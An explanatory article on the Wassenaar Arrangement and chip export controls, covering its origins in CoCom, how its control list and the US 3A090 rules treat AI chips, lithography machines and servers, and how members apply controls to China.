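# The Wassenaar Arrangement, chip export controls and where AI data centres can be built

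## What is the Wassenaar Arrangement, and how can it affect a data centre?

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 states to control exports of conventional arms and dual-use items, which are goods, software and technical knowledge with both civilian and military uses. Governments agreed to set it up in December 1995 in Wassenaar, a suburb of The Hague, and it has operated since 1996 with a small secretariat in Vienna. The members, officially called Participating States, agree on a common list of items and then control those items through their own laws. The list includes some chips and some of the machines used to make chips. AI data centres need large numbers of chips, so the list can affect who can build them and where.

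The Wassenaar Arrangement affects data centres only indirectly. It cannot issue export licences or stop shipments; only governments can, under national law. Many members also control items that are not on the Wassenaar list, and the United States applies its export law to goods made in other countries as well. People often loosely call all of these controls "Wassenaar". The distinction matters to a company planning a data centre because the United States can change the rules it wrote alone at any time, while changing the Wassenaar list requires the agreement of all 42 members.

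### How a government controls an export

Most goods can be exported without government permission. A government publishes a list of the items it controls, with technical descriptions, and an exporter whose product fits one of them must apply for a licence (an "authorisation" in EU law), which is permission for that particular export. The exporter must work out whether a product fits. The UK government's *The UK military list of items that require export authorisation* (2013), a guidance page still in use, makes exporters responsible for checking the latest version of lists that change about twice a year. An unlisted item may still need a licence if officials fear that it will end up in, for example, a weapons programme.

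Officials then weigh the buyer, the use and the destination. Wassenaar members notify one another after refusing certain sensitive exports, and these notices give some idea of what officials consider. The model notice in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) has fields for the item and quantity, the name and address of each intermediary, the final user, the stated use and the reason for refusal. Intermediaries matter because goods can change hands on the way. In 1998 members also adopted a list of questions about arms sales, later amended, which includes whether a state is buying more than it plausibly needs, since the surplus may go to someone else. The questions are not binding and concern weapons, but a licensing officer might well ask the same about a small trading firm that orders several thousand AI chips.

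Dual-use items are hard cases for export controls because they have both civilian and military uses. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with eight computer-controlled machines for milling propellers. The machines were not weapons, but the US government believed they made Soviet submarines much harder to detect. AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are processors built to train or run AI models in data centres. They raise the same difficulty because they carry out a huge number of simple calculations at once, and those calculations look much alike whether the model belongs to a hospital or an army.

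If a government refuses such sales alone, the buyer may simply turn to a foreign rival. Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a study for the US Congress, explains why governments might act together: controls work better when the buyer cannot get the goods elsewhere, and they cost exporters less when competitors face the same limits. The US Defense Department concluded in 2007 that strict US controls had encouraged other countries, including allies, to build rival space industries, though some analysts dispute this. Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, urge the US government to work with its partners to deny China the chipmaking equipment it needs for its military ambitions.

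### From CoCom to Wassenaar

Western governments first coordinated their export controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which was formed in the winter of 1949–50. It never had more than 17 members, most of them in NATO, and it targeted the Soviet Union, its allies and China. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and its members never published its lists, so scholars had to reconstruct them by comparing national lists.

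A CoCom member that wanted to sell certain advanced goods to a proscribed country needed an exception, which required the consent of every other member. CoCom's strength came from this power to veto one another's exports. Casey notes that the United States both requested the most exceptions and cast the most vetoes, which its partners noticed. CoCom also had a "no-undercut" rule, which barred members from licensing a product for a particular country once another member had refused to.

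After the Soviet Union collapsed, many US allies came to see CoCom as an obstacle to bringing Russia into the world economy. The members agreed in November 1993 to close it, and it ended on 31 March 1994. They kept its lists in force nationally until they had a replacement. Russia joined the talks on that replacement in September 1995. In July 1996 the 33 founding states, including Russia, approved the Wassenaar Arrangement's founding text, the Initial Elements. The new lists applied from November.

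So the main target of the old committee became a full member of the new one. Wassenaar names no target country, and under the Initial Elements it "will not be directed against any state or group of states". It has neither the veto over exports nor the no-undercut rule. Members still need unanimity, but only for decisions they take together. Russia can therefore block a new entry on the list, as it has in recent years, but no member can block another's exports, so Russia cannot stop a Dutch sale to Taiwan.

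The agreement is also political rather than legal. Members undertake to control everything on the list, but they have signed no treaty, and no court could hold them to it. For that reason, US administrations have never sought formal approval from Congress to take part. Russia and Ukraine qualify even the undertaking. In a footnote to the 2014 version of the Initial Elements, they describe the list as a "reference list" that helps in the selection of goods.

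American critics complained about this early on. In 2001 the Senate Banking Committee called Wassenaar "the least effective" of the international export control regimes, partly because it had no rule against undercutting. John Holum, a senior State Department official, had already told senators in 2000 that "Wassenaar is not and cannot be COCOM". That seems right, since the founders wanted openness about arms sales and some restraint in them, and they could hardly have run an embargo against a fellow member. The criticism matters more now that several members want to keep certain chips from a particular country.

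### From a proposal to a licence

A new control starts as a proposal in the Experts Group, a group of technical specialists that reviews the list. The Netherlands chairs it in 2026. The specialists consider whether countries outside the Arrangement also make the item, whether governments could control its export in practice, whether they can describe it clearly and objectively, and whether another export control regime already covers it.

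Recommendations go to the Plenary, the meeting of all members, normally held once a year in December. A single objection blocks a proposal. According to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, adding a technology can take up to three years, while Nvidia releases a new generation of AI chips roughly every year. Much of what members approve is routine updating. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), members revised entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, among others, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. The chair mentioned no change on AI chips. The next Plenary is in December 2026, the Arrangement's thirtieth anniversary.

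The secretariat then publishes the list, which CoCom did not do. Arms have a separate list with 22 main entries. The dual-use list has nine categories. The third, electronics, covers chips and chipmaking equipment, and the fourth covers computers. Two shorter lists identify items that members regard as sensitive or very sensitive.

The list has no legal force until members write it into national law, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page warns that the dates vary from state to state. The EU does this for all its countries at once through an annex to its dual-use regulation. The European Union's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025) presents the annual update as a way of meeting commitments under Wassenaar and the other regimes. The lag can be almost a year. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) records that the November 2025 update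 took in the Wassenaar list of 5 December 2024, and within weeks the Plenary had agreed on a newer one. Britain, now outside the EU, keeps its own list. The UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) marks in the margin the items that Wassenaar members class as sensitive or very sensitive.

Each member then decides for itself whether to license an export. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page describes this decision as "the sole responsibility of each Participating State". Two members can therefore apply the same control-list entry to the same buyer and reach opposite decisions without either breaking a rule.

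Members do tell each other about refusals. For ordinary dual-use items they send a summary twice a year, and for sensitive items they report each refusal separately within 60 days. A member that approves a sensitive export after another member has refused an essentially identical one in the past three years must notify all the others within 60 days. It need not ask beforehand, so the goods may have left by the time the notice arrives. The procedure covers only exports to non-members, so it doesn't apply to a refusal to supply Russia, which is a member. The notices are confidential, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how often members approve exports that others have refused. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, reports that a few members consistently held back from these exchanges in earlier years, though participation has reportedly improved.

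### Who is in and who is out

Membership reflects the history of arms and industrial exports and only partly matches today's trade in AI hardware. The most important non-member is Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips.

| Country | Member? | Part in the supply of AI servers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Designs most AI chips; makes etching, coating and inspection machines |
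| Netherlands | Yes | Makes the most advanced lithography machines |
| Japan | Yes | Makes chipmaking equipment, silicon wafers and chemicals |
| South Korea | Yes | Makes most of the fast memory that AI chips need |
| Germany | Yes | Makes mirrors and lasers for lithography machines |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Home of Arm, whose processor designs many servers use |
| India | Yes, since 2017 | Has many chip designers and a growing data-centre industry |
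| Taiwan | No | Makes and packages AI chips; its companies assemble servers |
| China | No | Large market for AI chips; designs and makes its own |
| Singapore | No | Trading and data-centre hub |
| Malaysia | No | Tests and packages chips; hosts many new data centres |
| Israel | No | Designs chips, including networking chips for AI servers |
| United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | No | Buy AI chips for large data-centre projects |

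A country outside Wassenaar may still require licences. Casey points out that non-members also draw on the international lists, partly to meet every state's UN Security Council obligations to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel all have control lists that borrow heavily from Wassenaar's or the EU's, but they have no vote on the Wassenaar list and don't receive the confidential notices.

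### One AI server, from lithography machine to data centre

The route begins in Veldhoven, in the southern Netherlands, where ASML assembles lithography machines. These machines print with light, projecting the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer that has a light-sensitive coating. DUV machines use deep ultraviolet light, while EUV machines use extreme ultraviolet light, which has a much shorter wavelength and prints the finest patterns. ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines. Their mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany and need no licence to reach the Netherlands, because most dual-use items move freely within the EU. Parts of the light source come from San Diego, so US export law applies to them.

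The finished machine goes to a factory of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Wassenaar works here as its founders intended. EUV machines are on the common list, the EU has copied the entry into its law, and the Dutch government decides whether to license the shipment. Lithography is only one step in making a chip. Other machines etch the pattern into the wafer, lay down thin films of material and check for defects, and the factory repeats the cycle for dozens of layers over several months. Many of those machines come from the United States and Japan, and each one on a control list needs permission from the government of the country it leaves.

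Nvidia also has to send the chip's design from California to Taiwan. The design travels as data and doesn't pass through customs, but export law can treat a file that crosses a border much like a physical shipment.

After TSMC makes the AI processors, it packages them, which means mounting each one beside stacks of very fast memory so that data has only millimetres to travel. Much of that memory comes from South Korea, so the supplier may also need a licence from the South Korean government.

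The packaged chips then go to a server maker such as Foxconn or Quanta. A typical server of the H100's generation holds eight of them, along with ordinary processors, networking equipment, power supplies and cooling. If the assembly plant is in Taiwan, the chips don't cross a border at this stage. But many servers for American customers are assembled in Mexico, so the chips may need a licence to leave Taiwan, and the servers may need a Mexican licence to go to the United States.

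Suppose instead that a Taiwanese plant builds the server for a data centre in Malaysia. Taiwan's government may require a licence, and so may the US government, even if the server has never been on American soil. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that controls dual-use exports, can use the Foreign Direct Product Rule to forbid a foreign manufacturer from exporting goods that are the direct product of controlled US technology or software. Advanced AI chips depend on both. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department whom Casey quotes, said that some allies resent this reach into their companies' business, while others welcome it because they lack the legal powers or political will to impose such controls themselves.

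The US requirement at this last border comes from the US control list, not from Wassenaar. Wassenaar members have never jointly adopted the list's entry for advanced AI chips. Wassenaar has more influence at the start of the route, over the machines a country needs to make such chips. Putting the data centre in India, a Wassenaar member, would not help the buyer. Membership commits a state to control its exports but gives it no right to import, so the server could need the same US licence there.

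## Which AI chips and chipmaking machines does the Wassenaar list cover?

The Wassenaar list covers EUV lithography machines, some chip-design software and computers above a certain speed. It has no entry written for AI chips. Some AI servers fall under the computer entry, but that entry is based on speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which AI hardly uses. It therefore covers a server with eight H100s but not one with eight B300s, even though the B300 is a later Nvidia chip that is more than three times as powerful by the American measure.

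### How to read the codes

In the Wassenaar entry 3.A.1, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. Other entries use B for production and testing machines, C for materials, D for software and E for technology, which in export law means technical knowledge such as designs and manufacturing instructions. The EU, Britain and the United States write 3.A.1 as 3A001.

The first digit after the letter usually shows where a control comes from. In the EU list, 0 means Wassenaar, 1 the international regime for missiles, 2 the one for nuclear supplies, and 5 the 500 series, which covers items that Wassenaar did not adopt by consensus. The US entry for advanced AI chips, 3A090, is an exception because it has a zero even though the United States wrote it alone. The British list is easier to use because the UK government prints a W beneath each classification that comes from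 Wassenaar.

*EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (The Brussels Times, September 2026) reported that the EU was adding some advanced computing chips to its export control list. According to *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from the German trade software maker AEB, the EU expanded its list of integrated circuits under 3A501. That is a 500-series entry, so the Wassenaar list has no equivalent.

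### Chips and chip designs

Entry 3.A.1 mostly covers chips with properties useful in weapons, spacecraft or radar. Some withstand high doses of radiation or work above 125°C. Others convert analogue signals to digital ones very quickly, or have an unusually large number of connections and can be reconfigured after manufacture. Nvidia's H100 AI chip fits none of these descriptions, and the entry has no threshold for how fast a chip does AI calculations.

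Entry 3.A.1.a.9 covers "neural network integrated circuits", but this probably doesn't include AI chips such as Nvidia's H100, even though they run neural networks. The entry is decades old, and the list does not define the term. Category 4 defines a related term, "neural computers", as machines whose hardware can change the connections between its components in response to earlier data. An H100 doesn't work that way, because it stores a neural network's connections as numbers in memory, and software changes them. Governments also seem to have read the chip entry narrowly. If it had covered Nvidia's data-centre chips, BIS would have had little need to write 3A090 in 2022.

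The list comes closer to covering AI chips in its controls on technical knowledge. Entry 3.E.2 covers technology for developing or producing certain processor cores, including those that can complete more than four 64-bit floating-point operations per clock cycle. (Floating-point numbers are stored in a form similar to scientific notation.) An H100's cores almost certainly qualify. The list can therefore cover the design files Nvidia sends from California to Taiwan, even though it does not cover the finished chip when it is exported from Taiwan.

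The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), which contained the EU list until November 2026, exempts information in the public domain and basic scientific research. A published paper on chip architecture therefore needs no licence, but the confidential files a factory works from may well need one.

### Lithography machines

The lithography entry, 3.B.1.f, covers EUV machines without naming them. A machine that projects patterns onto wafers falls under the entry if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that its light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres. The second is that it can print features of 45 nanometres or less, according to this formula:

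Minimum feature size = 0.35 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can handle, and a larger one allows finer printing. ASML's standard EUV machines easily meet both conditions. They use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and have a numerical aperture of 0.33, so the formula gives about 14 nanometres.

The best DUV machines fall just outside the list. They use light of exactly 193 nanometres, and the wavelength test covers only shorter wavelengths. They also hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. The formula then gives 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or 50 nanometres, just above the limit.

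In practice these machines print finer patterns than that. ASML advertises a resolution of 38 nanometres, because chipmakers have improved on the factor of 0.35 used in the formula. With a factor of 0.27, the formula gives 39 nanometres. A factory can also expose a wafer several times to print still finer patterns. The constant in the technical note therefore keeps these DUV machines off the Wassenaar list, and governments that want to control them have to do so nationally.

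The Wassenaar list also covers several products that EUV machines depend on, including blank EUV masks (a mask carries the pattern that the machine projects), light-sensitive coatings for EUV wavelengths and, since 2019, software that calculates the patterns for EUV masks. The general notes of the EU list apply its entries to used goods as well as new ones.

### Other chipmaking machines

The list covers much less of the equipment for the other steps. It includes some machines that grow crystal layers on a wafer, some that shoot charged atoms into it, and systems that move wafers in a vacuum between certain controlled tools. It has no general entry for machines that etch patterns into silicon or deposit ordinary films.

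The Wassenaar list used to include an entry for plasma-etching machines. In 2015 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that Chinese buyers could already get comparable machines from a domestic supplier, and Wassenaar members then removed the entry. This followed the Arrangement's criteria, which include whether countries outside it make the same item. A control may still be worth having if it slows down buyers who have a local alternative, particularly when that alternative is worse or scarce. The United States evidently came to think so, since it later controlled advanced etching machines again under its own law.

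### Software for designing the next transistors

In December 2021 members agreed to control exports of software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors. A transistor is a switch, and its gate turns the current on and off. In the FinFET transistors of the H100 and B300, the gate wraps around three sides of the channel that carries the current. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate surrounds the channel completely, which reduces leakage and lets engineers make the switch smaller.

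The entry, 3.D.6, covers software that is specially designed to develop such chips and that either turns a description of a chip's logic into the geometrical layout a factory needs or optimises the chip's power use or timing. No one can lay out billions of transistors by hand, so a company without this software cannot realistically design an advanced chip. But the entry does not affect the design of an H100 or a B300. Members were trying to control a technology before it became common, which they seldom manage to do.

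The words "specially designed" can be hard to apply, because one software package may handle both old and new types of transistor. When BIS wrote the control into US law in August 2022, it delayed the start date for this item by two months and asked companies which features were specific to gate-all-around designs.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2021), dated 22 December, sets out the first revisions to the list since 2019. Fortunately, they came two months before Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

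### How Wassenaar measures a computer

The main test for computers, in Category 4, is Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The European Commission's regulation defines APP as an adjusted peak rate for "64-bit or larger floating point additions and multiplications". APP is measured in Weighted TeraFLOPS (WT), and one WT is a trillion adjusted operations per second.

To calculate APP, an exporter first finds the highest rate, R, at which each processor can perform 64-bit additions and multiplications. The exporter multiplies that rate by a weight, W, and adds up the results:

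APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. A vector processor applies one instruction to a long row of numbers. To count as one under the list, it must have at least eight registers that hold 64 numbers each. Vector processors get the higher weight because they traditionally came closer to their theoretical speed on scientific problems. Nvidia's chips handle numbers in groups of 32, so 0.3 appears to be the right weight for them, though the definition predates chips of this kind. A processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic scores zero, however fast it is at other tasks.

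Entry 4.A.3.b covers computers with an adjusted peak performance (APP) above 70 weighted teraflops (WT). The threshold was 0.75 WT when the United States adopted APP in 2006, and older texts that are still online give 29 WT. Members keep raising the threshold because ordinary computers keep getting faster.

When calculating a computer's APP, the exporter counts only processors that work simultaneously and share memory through hardware. Computers on an ordinary network don't count as one machine, so a data centre with thousands of separate servers has no combined APP. Entry 4.A.3.g also covers some equipment that provides external connections between computers at more than two gigabytes per second, but it exempts common types of network controller.

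### Why 64-bit arithmetic suits weapons better than AI

A 64-bit number holds about 16 significant digits. Simulations of a nuclear explosion or the airflow around a missile divide time into tiny steps and calculate each step from the one before. A rounding error in an early step carries into every later step and may grow. High precision keeps these errors small, so a government worried about weapons simulation has good reason to measure 64-bit speed. El Capitan, the supercomputer the United States uses to simulate its nuclear weapons, has AMD chips with unusually strong 64-bit arithmetic.

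Neural networks can work with much less precise numbers. A model's answer depends on billions of numbers, and small errors in them tend to cancel out or make little difference. Training also corrects the model repeatedly from examples, so each step can be somewhat imprecise. Developers therefore train models largely in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic and often run them in 8 or 4 bits. A 16-bit number carries around three significant digits, and a 4-bit number can take only 16 values.

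Lower precision also saves space on the chip. The circuitry for multiplying two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so a designer can fit many small multipliers in the area of one 64-bit multiplier. Shorter numbers take up less memory too. A company that builds a chip purely for AI therefore has good reason to remove 64-bit circuits, and each one it removes lowers the chip's APP.

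Wassenaar's previous measure would have worked better for AI. Composite Theoretical Performance, which APP replaced in the mid-2000s, gave partial credit for operations on shorter numbers, with an 8-bit operation counting for about 42% of a 64-bit one. Officials wanted the new measure to separate specialised scientific computers from mass-market machines, and few people then expected 8-bit arithmetic to become a security concern.

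### The American measure

The US measure, Total Processing Performance (TPP), counts the operations that AI uses:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the exporter uses the one that gives the highest result. Because the number of operations is multiplied by the bit length, a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. The H100, for example, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 1,979 trillion 8-bit ones, so its TPP is about 15,800 either way.

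Nvidia's data sheets often give speeds "with sparsity", which assume that the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zero. BIS uses the speed without this shortcut, which for the H100 is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, half the 3,958 trillion on its data sheet.

A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. It makes it harder to avoid the TPP threshold by splitting a chip into smaller ones. Suppose Nvidia cut the H100's design into four equal chips and sold them separately. Each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the main US threshold of 4,800, and a buyer could wire the four together again. But each would have a quarter of the area, so its performance density would still be about 19, far above the limit. BIS counts only the area of silicon with modern three-dimensional transistors, so a manufacturer cannot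 lower the figure by adding cheap silicon with older transistors.

BIS set these thresholds for 3A090 in October 2023:

| Part of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a, first test | 4,800 or more | Any |
| a, second test | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b, first test | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| b, second test | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Part a covers the most powerful chips and part b covers a less powerful group. A chip neither designed nor marketed for data centres is exempt unless its TPP reaches 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, has a TPP of about 5,285, so it falls under part a. A related US entry, 4A090, covers computers that contain part a chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the US chip rule of November 2026, changes how the US treats destinations,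 customers and factories, but its summary includes no change to these thresholds.

### Both measures on the same hardware

Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100's peak 64-bit speed as 67 teraflops, or 67 trillion operations per second. With a weight of 0.3, its APP is 20.1 WT. Even with the vector weight of 0.9, its APP would be only 60.3 WT, so a single H100 stays below the Wassenaar threshold. Its TPP, however, is more than three times the American threshold.

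In a server, however, Nvidia connects eight chips so that each can read the others' memory directly, which appears to meet Wassenaar's test for adding up their performance. Together they reach 536 teraflops, or 160.8 WT at the lower weight. The server is therefore on the Wassenaar list as a computer, although no one wrote the entry with AI in mind.

The B300, by contrast, has a low APP and a high TPP. Nvidia's data sheet gives a set of eight 10 teraflops of 64-bit speed, or 1.25 per chip, so each chip has an APP of less than half a Weighted TeraFLOPS. Without sparsity, the same eight perform 108,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, or 13,500 trillion per chip, so each has a TPP of 13,500 × 4, or 54,000.

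The table adds the H20, which Nvidia designed for China to fit under the US thresholds. The APP figures leave out the servers' ordinary processors, which would add a few WT.

| Hardware | 64-bit teraflops | APP at weight 0.3 (at 0.9) | Above Wassenaar's 70 WT? | TPP per chip | Meets a 3A090 test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 67 | 20.1 (60.3) | No | 15,832 | Yes |
| Server with eight H100s | 536 | 160.8 (482.4) | Yes | 15,832 | Yes |
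| One B300 | 1.25 | 0.4 (1.1) | No | 54,000 | Yes |
| Server with eight B300s | 10 | 3 (9) | No | 54,000 | Yes |
| One H20 | 1 | 0.3 (0.9) | No | 2,368 | No |

Nvidia made this change within a single generation of chips. The B200, which came out shortly before the B300, has 37 teraflops of 64-bit speed, so eight of them have an APP of about 89 WT and exceed the threshold. A server with eight B300s is better at AI, but the Wassenaar list's computer entry doesn't cover it. Nvidia probably cut 64-bit speed for commercial reasons, since AI customers pay for 4-bit speed and few of them need 64-bit.

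Larger systems are harder to classify. Nvidia also sells a rack in which 72 chips of the B300's generation share memory. At the lower weight, these chips contribute about 30 WT and the rack's 36 ordinary processors contribute slightly more, for a total close to 70 WT. An exporter could reasonably ask for an official ruling, though it would be odd if the classification of one of the most powerful AI systems on sale depended on its ordinary processors.

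It can also be unclear whether the list covers a part. Entry 4.A.3.c covers circuit boards specially designed to combine processors into a computer above the threshold. An H100 mounted on a module that connects to seven others may fall under this entry, even though the bare chip does not.

Whether a listed server needs an export licence can depend on its destination. Global Affairs Canada, for example, generally applies its dual-use controls to every destination except the United States. A Canadian company could usually send an H100 server to Texas without a permit for the computer itself, but would usually need one to send it to Malaysia.

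TPP is clearly the better measure of an AI chip, but it ignores memory. A chip running a large language model often spends more time waiting for data than calculating, and the H20 moves data to and from memory faster than the standard H100 does (4 terabytes per second against 3.35). The H20's TPP is about 15% of the H100's, which understates its value to a company that mainly runs models. BIS has partly filled this gap by adding high-bandwidth memory, when sold separately, to 3A090.

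Performance density also has the side effect of favouring wasteful designs. The H20 has the same 814 square millimetres of silicon as the H100, which gives it a density of 2.9, so it passes. A chip with the same performance and half the area would have a density of 5.8 and need a licence under part b. A manufacturer can therefore stay within the rules by using more silicon than it needs, which raises costs but doesn't reduce what the buyer can compute.

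### What the latest Plenaries changed

Members have agreed on little that affects AI hardware since the software control of 2021. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) lists new controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and on technology for making metal powders for high-performance 3D printing. The only chip-related change clarified the entry on epitaxy-covered substrates, which are wafers with a crystal layer grown on top. Russia did not block these decisions, so members can still agree by consensus on new controls in some fields.

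The 2025 Plenary revised controls on items such as lasers and cameras, but the Wassenaar Arrangement reported no change on AI chips or chipmaking equipment. The EU updated its own list to match on 20 November 2026. In late November, the Wassenaar Arrangement still presented the 2025 list as current. The December 2026 Plenary, under a South Korean chair, may revise it.

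## How do member states apply the regime to China?

Wassenaar members have no common policy on China, since each government makes its own licensing decisions. The United States has treated advanced computing itself as a military concern, while the Netherlands and Japan write rules that name no country, and they judge each sale separately. In January 2026 the US government began considering AI chip sales to China that it had previously refused almost automatically.

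### What the founding text allows

The Initial Elements, the Wassenaar Arrangement's founding text, makes preventing "destabilising accumulations" a central aim. It does not define the phrase, which broadly means a military build-up large enough to upset the balance in a region. Members also undertake to ensure that their exports do not strengthen military capabilities that threaten security and stability. They intend to work together to keep sensitive dual-use items from military users if "the behaviour of a state" causes them serious concern. When the Arrangement began, American officials gave Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea as examples of such states. China was not among them, and members have never jointly declared it to be such a state.

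The Wassenaar text rules out targeting any state or interfering with "bona fide civil transactions" or with states' right to acquire legitimate means of self-defence. These limits apply to what members do together, so although a Chinese diplomat could cite them against a ban on AI chips, each member remains free to refuse exports under its own law. A member could therefore refuse China every item on the list, or license them all and make the agreed reports, without breaking a Wassenaar rule.

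The nearest thing to a definition of a destabilising accumulation is a 1998 set of questions about arms sales. The questions also cover the buyer's motives, the balance of forces in its region and its acquisition of military technology. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018) sets no fixed order of priority for them, and none specifies how much computing power would count as destabilising.

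In 2003 members agreed to require a licence for dual-use items that are not on the control list if officials have warned the exporter of a possible military use and the destination is under a UN arms embargo, or a regional one that the exporting state observes. The UN has no arms embargo on China. The EU declared one in 1989, after the killings around Tiananmen Square, but only as a political statement that each government interprets for itself. In May 2022 Britain extended its military end-use control to China, so its officials can now require a licence for an unlisted item if they believe it is meant for the Chinese armed forces.

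### The American reading

When BIS first restricted AI chips for the whole of China in October 2022, it argued that advanced computing could help the Chinese armed forces design weapons, including nuclear ones, plan operations and logistics, and run autonomous systems. It also argued that the technology could help the state monitor its citizens. China has a policy of "military-civil fusion", which encourages companies and the armed forces to share technology. On this view, an honest civilian buyer offers little reassurance, because the government may later obtain the chips or the models trained on them.

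Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, had described a broader aim a few weeks earlier. He said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips, but now needed the largest lead it could get. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an essay comparing CoCom with today's controls on China, quotes his hope that export controls could impose costs on adversaries and "even over time degrade their battlefield capabilities". According to Scowcroft's *Export Controls Beyond Security*, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 had already allowed more flexible controls based on economic security, beyond the traditional concern with the spread of weapons.

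The military argument for limiting chip exports is stronger for uses that need many chips. Engineers can train drone-steering software with a modest number of chips, and no export control is likely to keep so few from an army. A limit on a whole country has more effect on projects that need tens of thousands, especially the largest general-purpose models. The case for such a limit therefore depends heavily on how useful those models prove to armed forces.

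### Rules that name no country

The Netherlands is the clearest case of a member applying the Wassenaar list itself to China. EUV machines are on the list, and in 2019, after American lobbying, the Dutch government did not renew ASML's licence to ship one to a Chinese customer. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

The Netherlands announced national controls on some DUV machines in March 2023. Liesje Schreinemacher, then the trade minister, explained them to parliament in a letter that named neither China nor ASML. She gave three aims: to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as military ones, to avoid long-term strategic dependence, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. Her government called the rules country-neutral and promised to consider each application separately. Only the first aim fits easily within Wassenaar's purposes, and the aim of preserving leadership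 is close to Sullivan's.

Japan did much the same in July 2023 for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment. Yasutoshi Nishimura, then trade minister, said Japan wanted to prevent military use and had no particular country in mind. But exporters could use simpler licences for 42 countries and territories, and China was not one of them.

Neutral wording lets officials approve a harmless sale and gives China less to complain about. But the United States cannot know in advance what the Netherlands or Japan will license. Part of *Chips, China and Choke Points* (Steinfeld, 2025) covers the difficulty of securing allied support. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress on chipmaking equipment, would put more pressure on allies.

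India and South Africa make neither the most advanced AI chips nor lithography machines, so they have few such exports to refuse. Their official statements are mostly about access to technology. When India joined in 2017, its foreign ministry said membership would make it easier to obtain advanced technology for Indian defence and space programmes. South Africa's government decided in 1994 to take part in export control regimes and to use its place in them to ensure that they did not deny developing countries the technology they needed. Neither government was talking about China, though China raises a concern similar to South Africa's.

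### China's objection

Chinese officials call the US chip controls an abuse that stretches the idea of national security to protect American dominance in technology. In 2021 China took a broader version of this complaint to the UN General Assembly, in a resolution on peaceful uses of technology that expressed concern about "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries. The Assembly adopted it by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. Russia supported it and the United States voted against it, although both are Wassenaar members.

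The American rules discriminate, since they treat China differently from most other countries. That alone does not make them unjustified, because licensing is meant to treat buyers differently according to risk. China's own conduct also weakens its objection. In December 2024 it cited national security to ban exports specifically to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. It suspended the ban about a year later.

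### Does general AI capability fit Wassenaar's purpose?

AI chips could plausibly meet Wassenaar members' criteria for listing dual-use items, which say that an item should be a major or key element in developing, producing, using or enhancing military capabilities. An army can enhance its capabilities without accumulating more arms, for example by making its existing missiles more accurate. A control on China's general AI capability would fit badly with the narrower purpose of preventing accumulations of arms, because many AI chips have civil uses, such as recommending videos, and a rule for a whole country blocks many civil sales.

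The aim of keeping the largest possible lead is much harder to fit within the Arrangement. The Initial Elements concern military capabilities that threaten stability, and nothing in them commits members to keeping one country's industry ahead of another's. The United States could propose AI chips for the list on military grounds, but other members would have good reason to resist a proposal based on preserving a technological lead.

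China has also turned to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules, unlike Wassenaar's, are binding. In December 2022 it requested consultations with the United States over the chip controls, the first step in a dispute. WTO members generally may not restrict exports through licences, or treat buyers in one member country worse than buyers in another. The US controls appear to do both. The Dutch and Japanese rules are country-neutral, which avoids open discrimination, but they still restrict exports and so may also need a justification. *Not Trading With the Enemy* (Hrynkiv and Lavrijssen, 2024) examines how far the WTO's national security exceptions could justify the chip controls of all three countries.

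The main exception lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in circumstances that include trade directly or indirectly supplying a military establishment, and "war or other emergency in international relations". A sale to a Chinese missile laboratory would clearly involve military supply, but for a sale to a video app company, the US government would have to show a link to the armed forces.

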